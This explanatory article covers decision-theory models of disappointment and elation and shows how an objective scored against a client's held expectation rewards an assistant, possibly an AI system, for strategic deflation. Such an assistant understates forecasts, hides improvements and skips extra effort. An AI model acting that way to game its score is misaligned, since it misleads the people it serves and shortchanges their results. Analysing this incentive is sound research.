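# Disappointment-averse objectives and the incentive to lower people's expectations

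## How an outcome's value can depend on what was expected

People feel disappointed when an outcome is worse than they expected. Since the 1980s, economists have included disappointment in decision theory, the study of how people choose, or ought to choose, when they are unsure what will happen. In their models, the value of an outcome depends partly on what the person expected. This means that delivering something better and getting a person to expect something worse can both make that person more satisfied. Doctors, firms and AI systems whose success depends on other people's satisfaction can often do either.

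The standard example comes from the economist David Bell's *Disappointment in Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (1988), in which a boss announces a bonus of $5,000. An employee who expected no bonus is delighted, while one who expected $10,000 is disappointed, even though both can buy the same things with the money.

### Expected utility

Bell's bonus poses a difficulty for expected utility theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) presents as the prevailing account of how to choose good means to one's ends. Under this theory, a person assigns each possible outcome a utility, a number for how much they want it. For each option, they multiply each outcome's utility by its probability and add up the results, then pick the option with the highest total.

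In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, a traveller choosing a holiday likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. On the utility scale, Amsterdam is set at 0 and Cardiff at 1. If the traveller is indifferent between a certain trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has a utility of 3/4, because 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4.

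That sum doesn't include what the traveller expected. Amsterdam counts for 0 if it was the only trip on offer, and it also counts for 0 if the traveller held the ticket, was almost sure of going to Cardiff, and lost. The probabilities affect how much weight Amsterdam gets beforehand, but not what it is worth on arrival. Gollier and Muermann (2006) write in *Optimal Choice and Beliefs with Ex Ante Savoring and Ex Post Disappointment* that people in this model judge the final outcome "in a vacuum". Bell thought real people were different. The 1985 journal version of *Disappointment in Decision Making Under Uncertainty* describes a lottery winner who may be much happier with $10,000 as the top prize than as the lowest prize, although most financial analyses would treat the two as equal.

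Defenders of expected utility reply that outcomes should be described more finely. "Amsterdam" and "Amsterdam after expecting Cardiff" become two outcomes, each with its own utility, and expected utility is calculated as before. But if an analyst may always add another feeling to the description, almost any pattern of choices can pass as rational, and the theory no longer rules much out. The reply also requires people to have preferences about very odd things, such as the regret of passing up a prize that nobody offered. Even under this reply, a change in the expectation still changes the value of getting Amsterdam, because the earlier expectation is now part of the outcome.

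### Disappointment, elation and the reference point

For Bell, disappointment is a reaction to an outcome that does not match up to expectations, and it grows with the size of the gap. *Elation* is the opposite feeling, when the outcome is better than expected. Bell used both to explain a common choice. Many people would swap a 50–50 gamble between $0 and $2,000 for a sure $950, although the gamble pays $1,000 on average. The textbook explanation is that the second thousand dollars is worth less to them than the first. Bell's explanation is that the sure $950 cannot disappoint, and that people will give up $50 for that. (Someone who loves the thrill of winning may well keep the gamble.)

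Disappointment differs from regret in that it requires only an expectation, not a rejected alternative. *On bad decisions and disconfirmed expectancies* (Zeelenberg, van Dijk and colleagues, 2000) separates the two with a choice between two options whose payoffs depend on chance. If a person picks an option that pays $100 and the other would have paid $250, they feel regret, because a different choice would have been better. If both options pay $50 when most other chance outcomes would have paid more, they have nothing to regret, since the other option was no better, but they are still disappointed. A client can therefore be disappointed even if their only choice was to hire somebody.

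The *reference point* is the level that a person compares an outcome with. Older work usually took it to be the status quo, or what the person already has. *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2006) argues that it is what the person expected. An employee who expected a salary of $60,000 and gets $50,000 takes the news as a loss, even though $50,000 is far more than no salary. Similarly, if two people are not at a concert and only one had expected to go, she plainly feels worse than the other. On the status quo view they should feel the same, because neither has lost anything she owned.

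People tend to mind a shortfall more than they enjoy a surplus of the same size, which is called *loss aversion*. Economists often express it as a number, λ (lambda), which is how many times as much a shortfall counts as an equal surplus. With λ = 2, falling 10 points short of the reference point hurts as much as beating it by 20 points pleases.

### Forecasts and held expectations

Disappointment depends on a person's *held expectation*, which is what they actually believe before the outcome arrives. This can differ from a forecast, which is what somebody states. A patient may hear "two weeks to recover" and privately count on one. A customer who has dealt with the same builder before may hear "done by June" and expect August.

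Stated forecasts affect people even when they have reason to doubt them. In *How the magnitude and precision of pain predictions shape pain experiences*, Derksen, Konttinen and colleagues (2024) ran two studies, each with 30 healthy volunteers, who received electric shocks on the forearm. Before each shock, the volunteers saw an on-screen forecast such as "low pain" or "very high pain". In the first study, the researchers told them that some of the forecasts would be wrong, and about half were. The volunteers reported disappointment when a shock hurt more than forecast and relief when it hurt less. In the second study, disappointment was greater after a precise forecast than after a vague one.

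But the forecasts in that experiment also affected the pain ratings, and people who had read a gloomy forecast tended to rate the pain higher. A gloomy forecast thus brought relief but also made the experience somewhat worse. These small laboratory studies of brief shocks show that a few words on a screen can change how people feel about what happens next, but they are a poor guide to how large the effects would be for salaries or building work.

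In Kőszegi and Rabin's account, the reference point is what the person believed in the recent past, from first thinking about the matter until shortly before the outcome. In their example, someone who has long expected $100 learns five minutes beforehand that it isn't coming. The person's beliefs change at once, but the sense of loss is still there five minutes later. If that is right, anyone who wants to lower the reference point has to start well before the outcome, because a last-minute warning does much less than an early one.

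People do this to themselves. Zeelenberg and colleagues describe an experiment in which psychology students took a test, estimated their own performance, and then estimated it again just before getting the results. The second estimates were lower, but only among students who believed that the test predicted success as a psychologist. Those who thought it was about careers in law, which they presumably cared less about, did not bother. Bell had suggested something similar: people who particularly hate disappointment may learn to be pessimists. Gollier and Muermann saw a difficulty for Bell's theory here, since if expectations were free to choose, everyone would want the gloomiest one available. (Some later models avoid this by calculating the expectation from the gamble itself, where no amount of talk can reach it.)

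### Why a designer might count disappointment

An *objective* is the quantity that a decision-maker tries to make as large as possible, such as profit, exam results or a customer rating. An *optimizer* is whatever chooses actions and forecasts to raise that quantity, such as an AI system, a firm or a doctor. Choosing the objective for an AI system is itself a research problem. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) lists the main approaches: infer what people want from their behaviour, have the system learn it in cooperation with them, or approximate it from human judgments. The best-known version of the last approach is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train one model to predict people's ratings and then train the AI system to get high predicted ratings.

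People mind being disappointed, which is the main reason to include disappointment in an objective even though doing so creates an incentive to talk expectations down. Bellini, Maccheroni and colleagues (2025), in *Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles*, give the examples of a novelist whose manuscript is rejected after years of hope and a marathon runner who prepares flawlessly but misses the race through injury. An objective that counted only the outcome would treat the novelist like someone who had never hoped to publish. For field evidence, Michelangelo Rossi and Felix Schleef, in *Quality Disclosures and Disappointment*, compared user ratings of films around the Academy Award nominations from 1995 to 2019, using films that weren't nominated as the comparison group. According to HEC Paris' *When Oscar Nominations Make Audiences Harsher*, a nomination can raise expectations so far that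 viewers end up less satisfied when the film fails to match them.

Disappointment also has practical consequences for whoever caused it. In a consumer study that Zeelenberg and colleagues review, disappointed customers complained to the provider and told other people about the bad experience, while regretful customers tended to switch providers. A firm might therefore want to take disappointment into account out of self-interest, as well as for the customer's sake.

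The other reason concerns interpreting people's choices correctly. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that much work on AI alignment assumes people more or less maximize expected utility, but people depart from it systematically, for example through loss aversion. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman called such departures "too widespread to be ignored, too systematic to be dismissed as random error". The most famous example involves four lotteries devised by the French economist Maurice Allais.

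| Lottery | Chance of $5 million | Chance of $1 million | Chance of $0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | none | 90% |
| B | none | 11% | 89% |
| C | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| D | none | 100% | none |

Most people prefer A to B, and also prefer D to C. Write u for utility. Preferring A to B means, after cancelling what the two lotteries share, that

0.10 × u($5 million) + 0.01 × u($0) > 0.11 × u($1 million).

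Preferring D to C means, after the same cancelling, that

0.11 × u($1 million) > 0.10 × u($5 million) + 0.01 × u($0).

These contradict each other, so no set of utilities fits both choices. Disappointment could explain them. Someone who wins nothing in lottery C had a 99% chance of becoming a millionaire, while someone who wins nothing in lottery A expected that result. The two outcomes feel very different, so a single value of u($0) can't represent both. *Disappointment and Dynamic Consistency in Choice under Uncertainty* (Loomes and Sugden, 1986) adds a simple term for disappointment and elation to a model of choice and finds that it accounts for many of the known violations of expected utility. Other theories can also explain Allais's lotteries, for instance by letting people give extra weight to the worst cases, so the choices alone don't prove that disappointment is the cause. But a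 designer who infers what people want from their choices without modeling disappointment risks getting it wrong.

Some AI developers have deliberately put reference points into their training objectives. *KTO* (2024) builds on prospect theory, Tversky and Kahneman's account of choice, in which people judge gains and losses from a reference point and weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. *Humanline* (2025) reports a proof that the commonly used alignment objectives all contain a utility of this kind. The reference point in those objectives comes from the probabilities that models assign to text, not from what a user expected, so having one does not mean they reward low expectations. This section concerns a narrower kind of objective, the *disappointment-sensitive score*, which is higher when the outcome is better and lower when the expectation it is compared with is higher.

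### A job worth 40 or 80 points

Suppose an assistant, which could be a person, a firm or an AI system, takes on a job for a client. The result is equally likely to be worth 40 or 80 points to the client. The points measure the result's value before any elation or disappointment.

The assistant knows the odds, but the client has no record of earlier jobs, no second opinion and no idea what such jobs usually bring. The client's expectation therefore rests entirely on the forecast the assistant gives before starting. After the result arrives, the assistant receives a disappointment-sensitive score.

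An *honest forecast* states what the forecaster believes, including any uncertainty. For this job, that would be "40 or 80, with even odds". *Strategic deflation* means forecasting below one's own belief, or reporting only a low possibility, because a low expectation raises the score. For example, the assistant could tell the client to expect 40. Half the time the result would be 40, and the forecast would look exactly right. An assistant that had honestly misjudged the odds might say the same thing, so the wording alone doesn't show whether a forecast is strategic.

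## Four models of disappointment and where each gets its expectation

A client who hires the assistant for the 40-or-80 job might expect the average result, a single figure they would accept in place of the gamble, or a whole range of results. Economists have built models around each of these expectations, and the models give different values for the same job.

In the calculations below, a result of 80 points has a basic utility of 80, and the client knows the odds. Expected utility theory would therefore value the job at 60, and any difference from 60 comes from disappointment and elation.

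### Bell's linear model

In Bell's model, the expectation is the mean. Take a gamble that pays x with probability p and a smaller amount y otherwise, so that its mean is px + (1 − p)y. Each feeling grows in proportion to the distance from that mean:

disappointment after y = d × (mean − y)

elation after x = e × (x − mean)

Here d is the pain from each point of shortfall and e is the pleasure from each point of surplus. Wang (1989), in *A Study of the Disappointment Model in Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, works through the algebra. Adding the average feeling to the mean gives

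value = px + (1 − p)y − (d − e) × p(1 − p)(x − y).

Let d = 2 and e = 1. A result of 80 is 20 above the mean and brings 20 points of elation, while a result of 40 is 20 below it and brings 40 points of disappointment. On average, these feelings lower the job's value by 10 points, to 50. If d and e were equal, the client would still feel both emotions, but they would cancel out on average.

Bell's formula makes disappointment proportional to the shortfall from the mean, which has an odd consequence. Wang compares several lotteries that all have a mean of about $1,000, from a 10% chance of $10,000 to a 99.9% chance of $1,001. Winning nothing leaves a person about $1,000 below the mean in every lottery, so the formula treats it as equally disappointing. But someone who misses a 99.9% chance would surely be more upset than someone who misses a 10% chance. Bell also developed a more flexible version,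 in which the feelings depend directly on the probability of winning.

### Loomes and Sugden's curve

Loomes and Sugden also start from an average, but they let the feelings follow a curve. Each outcome x has a basic utility u(x), which is what it would be worth to someone with no expectations. The expectation is the average basic utility of the gamble, E[u]. The gamble's value is then the average, over all its outcomes, of

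u(x) + D(u(x) − E[u]).

The function D converts the gap between the outcome and the expectation into points of elation or disappointment, and D(0) = 0.

*Eliciting Gul's theory of disappointment aversion by the tradeoff method* (Abdellaoui and Bleichrodt, 2007) lists the assumptions about D. It is symmetric, so a shortfall hurts as much as an equal surplus pleases. It also gets steeper further from zero, so doubling the gap more than doubles the feeling. In the job example, both gaps are 20 points and equally likely, so the feelings cancel and the value is 60, however steep the curve is.

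Elation and disappointment don't cancel at other odds. Suppose D turns a surplus of g points into g²/40 points of elation, and a shortfall of g into the same amount of disappointment. If the chance of 80 is 90%, the mean is 76. Success beats the mean by 4 and failure falls 36 short of it, so the job is worth 73.1, almost 3 points less than its mean. If the chance of 80 is 10%, the mean is 44 and the job is worth 46.9, almost 3 points more than its mean.

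Some experimental evidence supports this pattern. Abdellaoui and Bleichrodt reanalysed data from 40 French students who chose between money gambles and 51 Spanish students who chose between medical treatments that offered different numbers of years of life. Only 4% of the Spanish students were averse to disappointment when the better result had a 10% chance, but 91% were when it had a 90% chance. The French students' choices changed in the same direction. Loomes and Sugden's was the only disappointment model in the comparison that fitted, although Abdellaoui and Bleichrodt caution that their method wasn't designed to test it.

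The value of 60 depends on D being symmetric. Chauveau and Nalpas (2010), in *Disappointment Models*, instead study investors who dislike risk, for whom a surplus adds less than an equal shortfall takes away. If D has a slope of 1 above the mean and 2 below it, the model is the same as Bell's, so the job is worth 50 again.

### Gul's dividing line

Gul (1991), in *A Theory of Disappointment Aversion*, adds a single number, β (beta), to expected utility theory. In Gul's model, the line between elating and disappointing results is the gamble's *certainty equivalent*, the sure amount that the person would find exactly as good as the gamble. This sounds circular, since finding the gamble's value requires knowing which results disappoint, and that depends on the value. But exactly one number, V, solves the equation

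expected elation = (1 + β) × expected disappointment.

Expected elation is the average amount by which results exceed V, counting zero when they don't, and expected disappointment is the average amount by which they fall short. With β = 0, V is the ordinary mean. With β = 1, the job gives

½ × (80 − V) = 2 × ½ × (V − 40),

so V = 53.3.

With β = 1, Gul's model gives the 40 two thirds of the weight and the 80 one third, so the average is 53.3. This is higher than Bell's 50, although disappointment counts double in both calculations. Bell adds feelings to the result, while Gul's β only changes each result's weight in the average.

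This form of the equation comes from Bellini and colleagues, whose paper connects Gul's model to expectiles, a tool from statistics. The mean is the number that minimizes the average squared error. If errors in one direction count more than errors in the other, the number that minimizes the weighted average is an *expectile*. Gul's V is the expectile when squared shortfalls count 1 + β times as much as squared surpluses.

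Bellini and colleagues also give the model new axioms, or conditions that a person's choices must satisfy. One of them, "disappointment hedging", applies when options X and Y are equally good and a third option, W, disappoints in exactly the same circumstances as X. Mixing W with Y must then be at least as good as mixing W with X, because Y may turn out well when W doesn't. Together with two more general conditions, this axiom produces Gul's model with β at or above zero. The outcomes no longer have to be sums of money, so the model can cover a medical treatment or a rejected manuscript.

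One choice is enough to measure β. Someone with β = 1 would find a sure 60 as good as a two-thirds chance of 80 and a one-third chance of 40. The paper also describes a learner that updates its estimate after each result, with larger corrections for bad surprises than for good ones. If the downward corrections are twice as strong, the learner's estimate ends up around 53.3 after many results of this job, without any theory of disappointment.

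### Comparing each result with every other

Kőszegi and Rabin don't reduce the expectation to a single number. They write the utility of an outcome c, compared with a reference level r, as

u(c|r) = m(c) + μ(m(c) − m(r)).

The first part, m(c), is *consumption utility*, the value of the outcome itself. The second part is *gain-loss utility*, the value of doing better or worse than r. In the simplest version, the function μ (mu) multiplies each point of gain by η (eta), the weight on gain-loss utility, and each point of loss by η × λ, where λ (lambda) is loss aversion. If the person thought several outcomes were possible, they compare the actual outcome with each of them and average the gain-loss utility, weighting each comparison by the probability of that possible outcome.

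With η = 1 and λ = 2, a client compares the outcome with both 80 and 40, giving each comparison half weight. For a client who gets 80, the comparison with 80 adds nothing and the gain of 40 over 40 adds 20, for a total of 100. For a client who gets 40, the comparison with 40 adds nothing and the loss of 40 against 80 counts double, so at half weight it subtracts 40 and leaves 0. The average is 50.

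Kőszegi and Rabin, in *Reference-Dependent Risk Attitudes* (2007), give a shortcut for this calculation:

value = mean − ½ × η(λ − 1) × average distance between two independent draws.

Two draws from the job differ by 40 points half the time, so the average distance is 20 and the value is 60 − 10 = 50.

The match with Bell is no accident, because for two outcomes the formulas are identical when d = ηλ and e = η. They come apart with three. Suppose the job could also bring 60 points, with all three results equally likely. In Bell's model, a result of 60 causes no feeling at all. In Kőszegi and Rabin's, the client is glad that it wasn't 40 and more upset that it wasn't 80. They cite an experiment in which people who won $5 from a lottery that could have paid $9 reported both good and bad feelings. (They knew of no evidence on which feeling is stronger.)

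| Model | Comparison point | Value of 40 or 80 | Value of 40, 60 or 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell, d = 2 and e = 1 | the mean | 50 | 53.3 |
| Loomes and Sugden, symmetric D | average basic utility | 60 | 60 |
| Gul, β = 1 | the certainty equivalent | 53.3 | 55 |
| Kőszegi and Rabin, η = 1 and λ = 2 | every possible result | 50 | 51.1 |

In *A Behavioral Analysis of Stochastic Reference Dependence*, Masatlioglu and Raymond (2016) proved that, across gambles of every kind, this version of Kőszegi and Rabin's model overlaps with other reference-dependent models only where it reduces to expected utility.

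Strong loss aversion can make a free chance of something better look bad. Suppose η = 1 and λ = 3, and a client who was certain to get 40 now has, at no cost, a 10% chance of getting 80 instead. The mean rises to 44, but the value falls to 36.8 because the client will usually get 40 after hoping for more. Kőszegi and Rabin mention a prisoner who is worse off with a small chance of release. Bell's formula has the same property when d − e is above 1. Gul's doesn't, since a better chance of the better result always raises V. An assistant that maximized Bell's or Kőszegi and Rabin's value with such weights would turn down free improvements on the client's behalf.

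### The Allais pattern with smaller prizes

Wang checks Bell's model against an experiment in which Kahneman and Tversky gave 95 people a version of Allais's lotteries with much smaller prizes. Of these people, 80% chose a sure $3,000 over an 80% chance of $4,000, but 65% chose a 20% chance of $4,000 over a 25% chance of $3,000.

In the second pair, each chance of winning is a quarter of what it was in the first, so under expected utility the preference should stay the same. As with Allais's own lotteries, no set of utilities fits both majority choices.

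In Bell's model, an 80% chance of $4,000 is worth 3,200 − 640 × (d − e). A 20% chance of $4,000 is worth 800 − 640 × (d − e), and a 25% chance of $3,000 is worth 750 − 562.5 × (d − e). Both majority choices follow if d − e is between about 0.31 and 0.65. Losing with an 80% chance of winning is disappointing enough to make the sure money attractive, but someone with a 20% or 25% chance mostly expects to lose, so losing disappoints them less.

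The weights used in the job example, where d − e = 1, are too strong to produce this pattern. They give the $3,000 option the higher value in both choices, as does Kőszegi and Rabin's formula with η = 1 and λ = 2. Milder weights produce the pattern in both models. In Gul's model, β = 1 is enough. The 80% chance of $4,000 is then worth $2,667, less than the sure $3,000, while the 20% chance of $4,000 is worth $444, more than the $429 for the $3,000 option. Loomes and Sugden's model can also produce the pattern with a symmetric curve. If D turns a gap of g dollars into g²/5,000, the $4,000 option is worth 2,893 against 3,000 in the first choice and 1,107 against 919 in the second.

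Kahneman and Tversky also ran the second choice as a two-stage game with 141 people. Players had a 75% chance of leaving with nothing in the first stage, and those who reached the second stage would face the sure $3,000 or the 80% chance of $4,000. The overall odds were again 25% and 20%, so the odds alone can't explain why 78% preferred the $3,000 this time. Wang's explanation is that a player who gets through the first stage expects to win, so losing would hurt much more.

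Researchers also disagree about whether such choices are reasonable. Abdellaoui and Bleichrodt report that Loomes and Sugden saw nothing irrational in consistently maximizing expected satisfaction, taking anticipated disappointment into account. Others, including Kahneman and Tversky, accepted that people violate expected utility but were reluctant to give it up as a standard for good decisions.

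### Personal equilibrium

What a person expects often depends on what they plan to do. A shopper who intends to buy shoes expects to own them, and this changes how she feels about leaving without them. Kőszegi and Rabin assume that she predicts her own behaviour correctly. A *personal equilibrium* is a plan that a person would carry out once she expects to.

Suppose that the shoes are worth $90 to her and that she knows the price will be $100. She weighs shoes and money separately, with η = 1 and λ = 2.

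1. If she expects to buy, buying gives her 90 − 100 = −10, with no surprises. Leaving without the shoes saves $100 that she expected to spend, which feels like a gain of 100, but she loses shoes that she was counting on, which feels like a loss of 180. The total is −80, so she buys.
2. If she expects not to buy, leaving gives her 0. Buying gives her −10, plus 90 for the unexpected shoes, minus 200 for the unexpected expense, or −120. She leaves.
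3. Both plans are therefore personal equilibria. Kőszegi and Rabin assume that she picks the one she likes best, the *preferred personal equilibrium*. Here that is not buying, because 0 is better than −10.

At a price of $150, buying would give her −60 and leaving would give her −30, even if she had expected to buy. She would therefore back out at the till, and since she can foresee this, she can't expect to buy.

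She also can't choose to lower her expectations below what she will actually do. Suppose the price is equally likely to be $0 or $45. The only personal equilibrium is to buy at either price, and paying $45 is painful because the shoes might have been free. When λ is above 7, she would be better off if the shop were closed. But she can't make herself expect to leave without shoes, because she knows she would take them if they were free.

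The timing of the choice matters too. Kőszegi and Rabin (2007) consider a person with a 50% chance of having to pay $100, who can insure against it for $55. With the same η and λ, being insured is worth −55 to someone who expects it, and being uninsured is worth −75 to someone who expects that. A person who commits well in advance has time to get used to either choice, so she insures. But if she has been expecting to go without insurance and decides at the last minute, the $55 feels partly like a loss, insuring is worth −87.5, and she stays uninsured. The job's value of 50 assumes that the client commits early and has time to form an expectation of 40 or 80.

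### Why recent beliefs and not the status quo

Before Kőszegi and Rabin, the main evidence that the status quo is the reference point came from experiments such as those on the *endowment effect*, in which people who have just received an object demand more to give it up than others would pay to get it. Kőszegi and Rabin point out that these people probably expected to keep the object, so the results also fit the view that expectations are the reference point. The effect is much smaller among experienced traders of sports cards, who may well expect to sell what they have just acquired. Shopkeepers also don't seem to experience selling their stock as a loss. And as with the missed concert, the status quo can't explain why a patient feels relieved to learn that she doesn't need a painful dental procedure after all.

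Kőszegi and Rabin call their assumption extreme and chose it mainly because it made sense of many scattered findings. Direct evidence for it was thin. The 2007 paper cites a study of the television game *Deal or No Deal*, in which contestants who had just had bad news turned down better offers than other contestants did, as if still comparing the offers with their earlier hopes. The theory also leaves some room for judgment, because an analyst has to decide when a person first started thinking about the matter.

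### Built-in and held expectations

A *built-in expectation* is one the model computes from the prospect itself. Gul's 53.3 follows from the two results, their odds and β, so it stays the same whether the assistant tells the client to expect 40 or 80, or says nothing. Kőszegi and Rabin's 50 is also fixed, because they assume the client believes the true odds. The assistant can raise either number only by improving the job.

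A held expectation is whatever the client believes, and conversation can change it. Kőszegi and Rabin's utility formula separates the probabilities of outcomes from the beliefs that serve as the reference point. The two match only because Kőszegi and Rabin assume rational expectations, and they note that the formula would work with any other theory of how people form beliefs. If the client believes whatever the assistant forecasts, the forecast becomes the reference point. Kőszegi and Rabin also prove that, for a given outcome, a lower reference point makes a person happier.

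Bell's model and Loomes and Sugden's can be read as using either a built-in expectation or the person's own. Their formulas compute the expectation from the odds, but the feelings they describe come from what a person expected beforehand, and the pessimists in *Disappointment in Decision Making Under Uncertainty* expect less than the mean. If a designer replaces the mean in Bell's formula with what the client says they expect, the assistant's forecast starts to affect the score.

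The incentive also depends on whose odds the designer uses. If the designer puts the odds the client believes into Gul's equation, a client who is sure of getting 40 values the job at 40. An assistant scored on that figure would have an incentive to raise the client's hopes rather than lower them. Low forecasts raise the score when it combines the real result with the client's expectation.

Kőszegi and Rabin discuss cases of this kind outside their main model. A car dealer may promise a very low price, wait until the buyer is used to the idea of owning the car, and then raise the price. The buyer now feels that walking away would mean losing a car, and may pay more than they would have agreed to at the start. This can backfire if the new price seems too high compared with the promised one. Tough talk early in bargaining may also change how the other side feels about a modest deal, as well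 as what it thinks it can get.

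## Why a lower expectation raises the score

Suppose a designer takes the simplest version of Kőszegi and Rabin's formula and uses the client's held expectation as the reference point. Write x for the result and r for what the client expected. The assistant's score is then

x + η(x − r) when the result beats the expectation, and

x − ηλ(r − x) when it falls short.

For a given result, lowering the client's expectation by one point raises the score by η points if the client is pleasantly surprised and by ηλ points if the client is disappointed.

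### The score for the 40-or-80 job

Let η = 1 and λ = 2 again, and suppose the client believes whatever single figure the assistant gives.

| Client expects | Score if the result is 80 | Score if the result is 40 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80 | −40 | 20 |
| 60 | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| 40 | 120 | 40 | 80 |
| 0 | 160 | 80 | 120 |

An assistant that forecasts the true average of 60 scores 50. If it forecasts 40, it scores 80, although the client gets the same work. To score 80 with an honest forecast, the assistant would have to raise both results by 30 points, to 70 and 110, and forecast 90. The 110 would beat the forecast by 20 and score 130, and the 70 would fall short by 20 and score 30, for an average of 80. Lowering the forecast by 20 points therefore raises the score as much as improving both results by 30 points. Forecasting 0 scores 120, which an honest assistant could match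 only by improving both results by 70 points.

The fuller honest forecast, "40 or 80, with even odds", also scores 50, as calculated earlier. The assistant can lower expectations with this kind of forecast too, by understating the chance of 80. If it says that chance is only 25%, its average score rises to 65. Each percentage point it takes off the chance adds 0.6 points, and either result is still consistent with what it told the client.

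Lowering the expectation raises the score even without loss aversion. With λ = 1, forecasts of 60, 40 and 0 score 60, 80 and 120. Loss aversion increases the gain from lowering an expectation that the result might miss. If the assistant tries different forecasts and keeps the ones that score best, it will end up with low ones, even if it doesn't intend to mislead anyone.

### The general result

Kőszegi and Rabin show in the first part of their Proposition 1 that a lower reference point makes a person happier for a given outcome. The result covers uncertain expectations as well as single figures. One set of beliefs counts as lower than another if it gives no greater chance of reaching any given level. For example, a 25% chance of 80 is lower than a 50% chance of 80. If the person cares about several things, such as shoes and money, this must hold for each of them.

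The paper's proof is the single word "Obvious", but the missing steps are short. Gain-loss utility always rises as the outcome increases relative to the reference level. Lowering the reference level therefore improves each comparison or leaves it unchanged, and the same is true of their average.

The same reasoning applies to Bell's model and to Loomes and Sugden's if a designer puts the expectation the client holds into them. The models differ in how much each further cut to the forecast raises the score. With the curve used earlier for Loomes and Sugden, where a gap of g points brings g²/40 points of feeling, forecasts of 60, 40 and 0 score 60, 80 and 160, so the incentive gets stronger as the forecast gets lower. Kőszegi and Rabin's general version assumes instead that people become less sensitive to each extra point as the gap widens. Once the client is sure to be pleasantly surprised,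 lowering the forecast further adds less and less to the score.

People's own reports fit the proposition. Zeckhauser and Viscusi (2025), in *Managed Expectations Theory*, ran four experiments with a nationally representative sample of more than 1,000 adults. Gloomier expectations went with feeling better about the outcome afterwards, whether the outcome was good or bad. They suggest that people deliberately make their own expectations gloomier for this reason. As evidence, they report that the good outcomes participants called "likely" happened far more often than the bad outcomes they called "likely". (People may also be quicker to call something likely when they need to guard against it.)

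### A weaker reward for improving

Deflation also changes how much the assistant gains from better work after giving its forecast. While the result is below the client's expectation, an extra point of quality adds 1 + ηλ = 3 points to its score, one for the better result and two for the smaller disappointment. Above the expectation, an extra point of quality adds only 1 + η = 2.

Suppose the job is heading for 40. The assistant could raise the result to 60 with extra effort, but it makes that effort only if doing so adds more than 50 points to the score. If the client expects 60, the effort raises the score from 0 to 60, so the assistant makes it. If the client expects 40, the effort raises the score only from 40 to 80, so the assistant leaves the job as it is and the client gets 40 instead of 60. The low forecast is then exactly right, partly because giving it led the assistant to skip the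 extra effort.

Kőszegi and Rabin find a similar effect in their model of taxi drivers, where a driver's expected earnings work as a target. A driver who has earned less than she expected by midday is more willing to keep working, because the afternoon's fares reduce a loss, while one who has earned more than she expected is more likely to go home. After the same morning, a driver is therefore more willing to keep working if she had expected to earn more. Studies of New York taxi drivers also found that drivers worked less later in the day when they had earned more early on, although researchers disagree strongly about how common this is.

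The score gives the assistant a reason to hide good news as well as to exaggerate bad news. If the assistant improves the job before giving the forecast and reports the improvement honestly, each extra point in the result adds only 1 to the score, because the expectation rises too. If it hides the improvement, each extra point adds 2 or 3. An assistant that raised both results by 30 points but still told the client to expect 60 would score 120, compared with 80 if it had announced the improvement.

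### Four premises

The argument that an optimizer will talk expectations down rests on four premises:

1. The score uses the held expectation.
2. The optimizer can move that expectation.
3. Moving it costs less than improving results.
4. Nothing else in the score falls with it.

When all four are true, the best forecast is the lowest one that the client will believe. But each of them can fail.

### Does the score use the held expectation?

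If the score uses a built-in expectation, as in Gul's model, the argument stops here.

However, a designer can unintentionally use the held expectation by asking people how satisfied they are, because their answers may already compare the outcome with what they expected. Kopalle and Lehmann (2006), in *Setting Quality Expectations When Entering a Market*, measured this among about 200 shoppers. The shoppers imagined having to buy car tires from an unfamiliar brand and estimated how long the tires would last. They then learned the actual tread life and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 7.

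According to the fitted formula, making tires last 10,000 miles longer raises an average shopper's satisfaction by 0.34 points if the shopper's expectation rises by the same amount. If the tires stay the same and the shopper expects 10,000 miles too few, satisfaction is 0.75 points higher than if the shopper had expected the right figure. Expecting 10,000 miles too many lowers it by 1.05 points. Lowering the expectation by 10,000 miles therefore raises satisfaction about twice as much as making the tires last 10,000 miles longer and telling the shopper. Each further reduction in the expectation adds less, as in Kőszegi and Rabin's general version. The fitted curve turns down once the tires outlast expectations by 30,000 miles, but any quadratic curve that flattens as it rises eventually turns down. Nobody drove on these tires, so the numbers are only a rough guide to how real buyers would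 feel.

Expectations matter in ratings of AI systems too. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people each use one of six language models for three tasks: generating an image, writing a message to an employer and inventing funny acronyms. Before starting, each person saw a web page that described the model accurately or presented it as a better or worse one. Changes in people's opinion of the model were closely related to whether they felt it had met their expectations (standardized coefficients of 0.47 and 0.50 on the two opinion scales), but had no clear relationship with the quality of what they produced (−0.01 and 0.11). The link with expectations is partly unsurprising, since someone who says a model fell short will probably also rate it lower.

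### Can the optimizer move it?

In the same experiment, a single web page changed people's expectations. Before using the model, people whose page oversold it rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.79 for people whose page undersold it. On a five-point scale of usefulness and ease of use, the averages were 4.21 and 3.96.

Most people have other information as well. Kopalle and Lehmann assume that a customer's expectation is a weighted average of the advertised quality and the true average quality, which the customer can partly learn from reviews, testing firms and reputation. In their main calculation, the average customer gives each half the weight. A client who did the same in the job example would expect 50 after a forecast of 40, and the assistant would score 65. To get the client down to 40, the assistant would have to forecast 20. A client who only half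 believes the forecast thus gives the assistant a reason to make it more extreme. (A client who also knows why the assistant forecasts low may discount it further.)

The client's knowledge of the possible results also limits how far a forecast can lower their expectation. In Gollier and Muermann's model, a person's expectation must lie between the worst and best possible payoffs. If the client knows that such jobs always bring 40 or 80, no forecast can make them expect 0, and the assistant can't score more than 80 by lowering its forecast. The score of 120 requires a client who doesn't know the worst possible result, like the client in the original example.

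### Does it cost less than improving results?

Writing "40" takes no more effort than writing "60". Kopalle and Lehmann assume that a firm can change its advertised quality without spending more, as long as the misstatement isn't large enough to cause legal trouble. In their model, the cost of actual quality rises with the square of quality, so going from 40,000 to 50,000 miles costs more than going from 30,000 to 40,000.

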